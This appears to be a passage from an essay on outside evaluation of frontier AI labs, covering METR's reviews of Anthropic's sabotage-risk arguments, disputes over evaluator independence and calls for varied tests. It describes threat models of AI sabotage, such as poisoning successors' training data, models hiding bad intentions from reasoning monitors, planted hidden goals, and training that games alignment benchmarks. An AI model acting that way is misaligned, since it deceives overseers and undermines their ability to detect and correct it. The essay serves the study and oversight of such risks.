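The result suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to show it. If access made no difference and one of the four teams failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. Three successes in three attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

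Unlike the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, the audit tested the assumption that auditors would notice a hidden goal. The audit resembles deliberately removing a known requirement from a software specification.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered the audit weak evidence about real cases, because the planted behaviour was broad, common, surprising and easy to trigger. METR was unsure whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated misbehaviour. Organisers could plant subtler goals, but only ones they have thought of.

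### Outside review of a written argument

That METR review was mainly about Anthropic's written argument that sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It argued that the models were too unreliable for complex sabotage, could not hide complicated plans and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

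METR worked on the review from August to October 2025. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted argument and a draft of an internal critique, and METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, and anyone monitoring the reasoning would miss them.

Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR found the problem by questioning an assumption instead of running another test on the model.

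METR accepted other assumptions, including that the overall risk was low if each of the nine routes to sabotage posed little risk. The review would not have revealed any other route that neither organisation had thought of.

In May 2026, a review by METR (2026) found a clearer omission in Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it completely. Anthropic had also relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it.

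In November, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These reviews challenged assumptions more than the audit or the exchange of models did. Still, METR agreed in all four that the risk was low. It may have been right, but two organisations that had overlooked the same thing would also agree. For Opus 4.6, METR based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. That evidence doesn't depend on staged tests, but it is available only after release.

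The terms of a review can limit what outsiders learn from it. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR later had much greater access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

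### The dispute over the evaluators

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published an open letter on how companies should treat evaluators who work inside them. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* asks companies to choose independent evaluators, give them the same access as highly privileged employees, let them publish their findings and protect them from retaliation. It also asks companies to use several organisations with different viewpoints and let them explain where their conclusions differ, which is the condition closest to independence of method.

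Two months later, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 members were not independent themselves. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic funder. Bak-Coleman acknowledged a few exceptions and invited corrections to his map of the connections, which he had made with extensive help from AI.

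Members of the project pointed him to their rules on independence, a standard called AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. The standard rules out financial or organisational control by the company under evaluation and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

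Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, answered that the rules leave large gaps. Their checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or are about to. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous four years. One member of METR's team for the November study of Anthropic was discussing a job at the company, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about current employment. Bak-Coleman's source for this is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what that question required.

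He also points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses Anthropic's rival OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, the rules would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid the arrangement. The public announcements don't indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Other critics focus on personal ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Curi reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

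A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, and METR has said that it takes no funding from leading AI companies. Companies and safety officials also say that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating models. METR's test for a conflict of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman accepts this test but thinks the network's members would fail it.

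Most of this dispute is about money and staff. It also matters for method, because people who trained together are likely to share assumptions, and concentrated research funding may reinforce those assumptions. But replacing METR with an evaluator that had no ties to the industry would do little to correct a shared omission if the new evaluator ran the same tests.

The evaluators also disagree about method. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims are too imprecise for this, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants evaluators to investigate their own hypotheses and publish the evidence, so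 that other scientists can judge the evaluators too.

Checking specific claims makes it easier to hold a company to them. Cotra's approach is better for finding omissions, because an evaluator who starts from a company's claims can easily overlook what the company left out. But that approach depends on publication, and Anthropic's redactions in November kept much of the evidence from outside scientists.

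### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. During its 2025 review, METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could check those answers against what the employees believed. METR had interviewed only one by the time it published.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

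The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. That could make omissions harder to find, since outsiders may learn about one of the company's assumptions most quickly from an employee who doubts it. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid conversations with staff and for protection against retaliation, but the protection covers only the evaluators.

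### Common standards or varied tests

Results from different tests are harder to compare. The Frontier Model Forum complains that evaluators design their studies differently because there are no technical standards for testing the most advanced models. If two evaluators reach different conclusions, readers can't tell whether the models differ or only the tests do. Common standards would also make it harder for a company to choose the test that makes its model look safest.

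Everyone who relies on the same test shares its omissions. For this reason, Knight and Leveson gave each program different acceptance tests. Developers can also train a model to do well on a test they know. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the published alignment benchmarks.

Evaluators can standardise their reports without standardising their tests. UK AISI has published an international network's evaluation principles, which take this approach. The principles call for reports detailed enough for others to replicate the results, and for quality checks such as reading test transcripts. They also recommend report templates but leave room for different methods.

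The epidemic forecast hubs also fixed the format and let teams choose their models. Evaluators could likewise use their own methods to examine the same version of an AI model and answer the same question, such as whether it could copy itself to computers outside the company. Each could also list the threats it had considered and the assumptions it had accepted without testing. Anyone could then compare the lists to see which assumptions nobody had tested.

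Evaluators have limited time, so they can't use a new method for everything. Abramowitz and colleagues advise that climate models should agree where observations settle a question and differ elsewhere, which suggests how evaluators could divide their work. Shared tests make most sense where experts know what a dangerous result looks like, as when a model breaks into a practice target. For deception and loss of control, where Cotra sees no settled methods, a shared test would be premature. Evaluators should occasionally use a different kind of test even for threats that seem well understood, since most atmospheric scientists thought they understood ozone loss before 1985.
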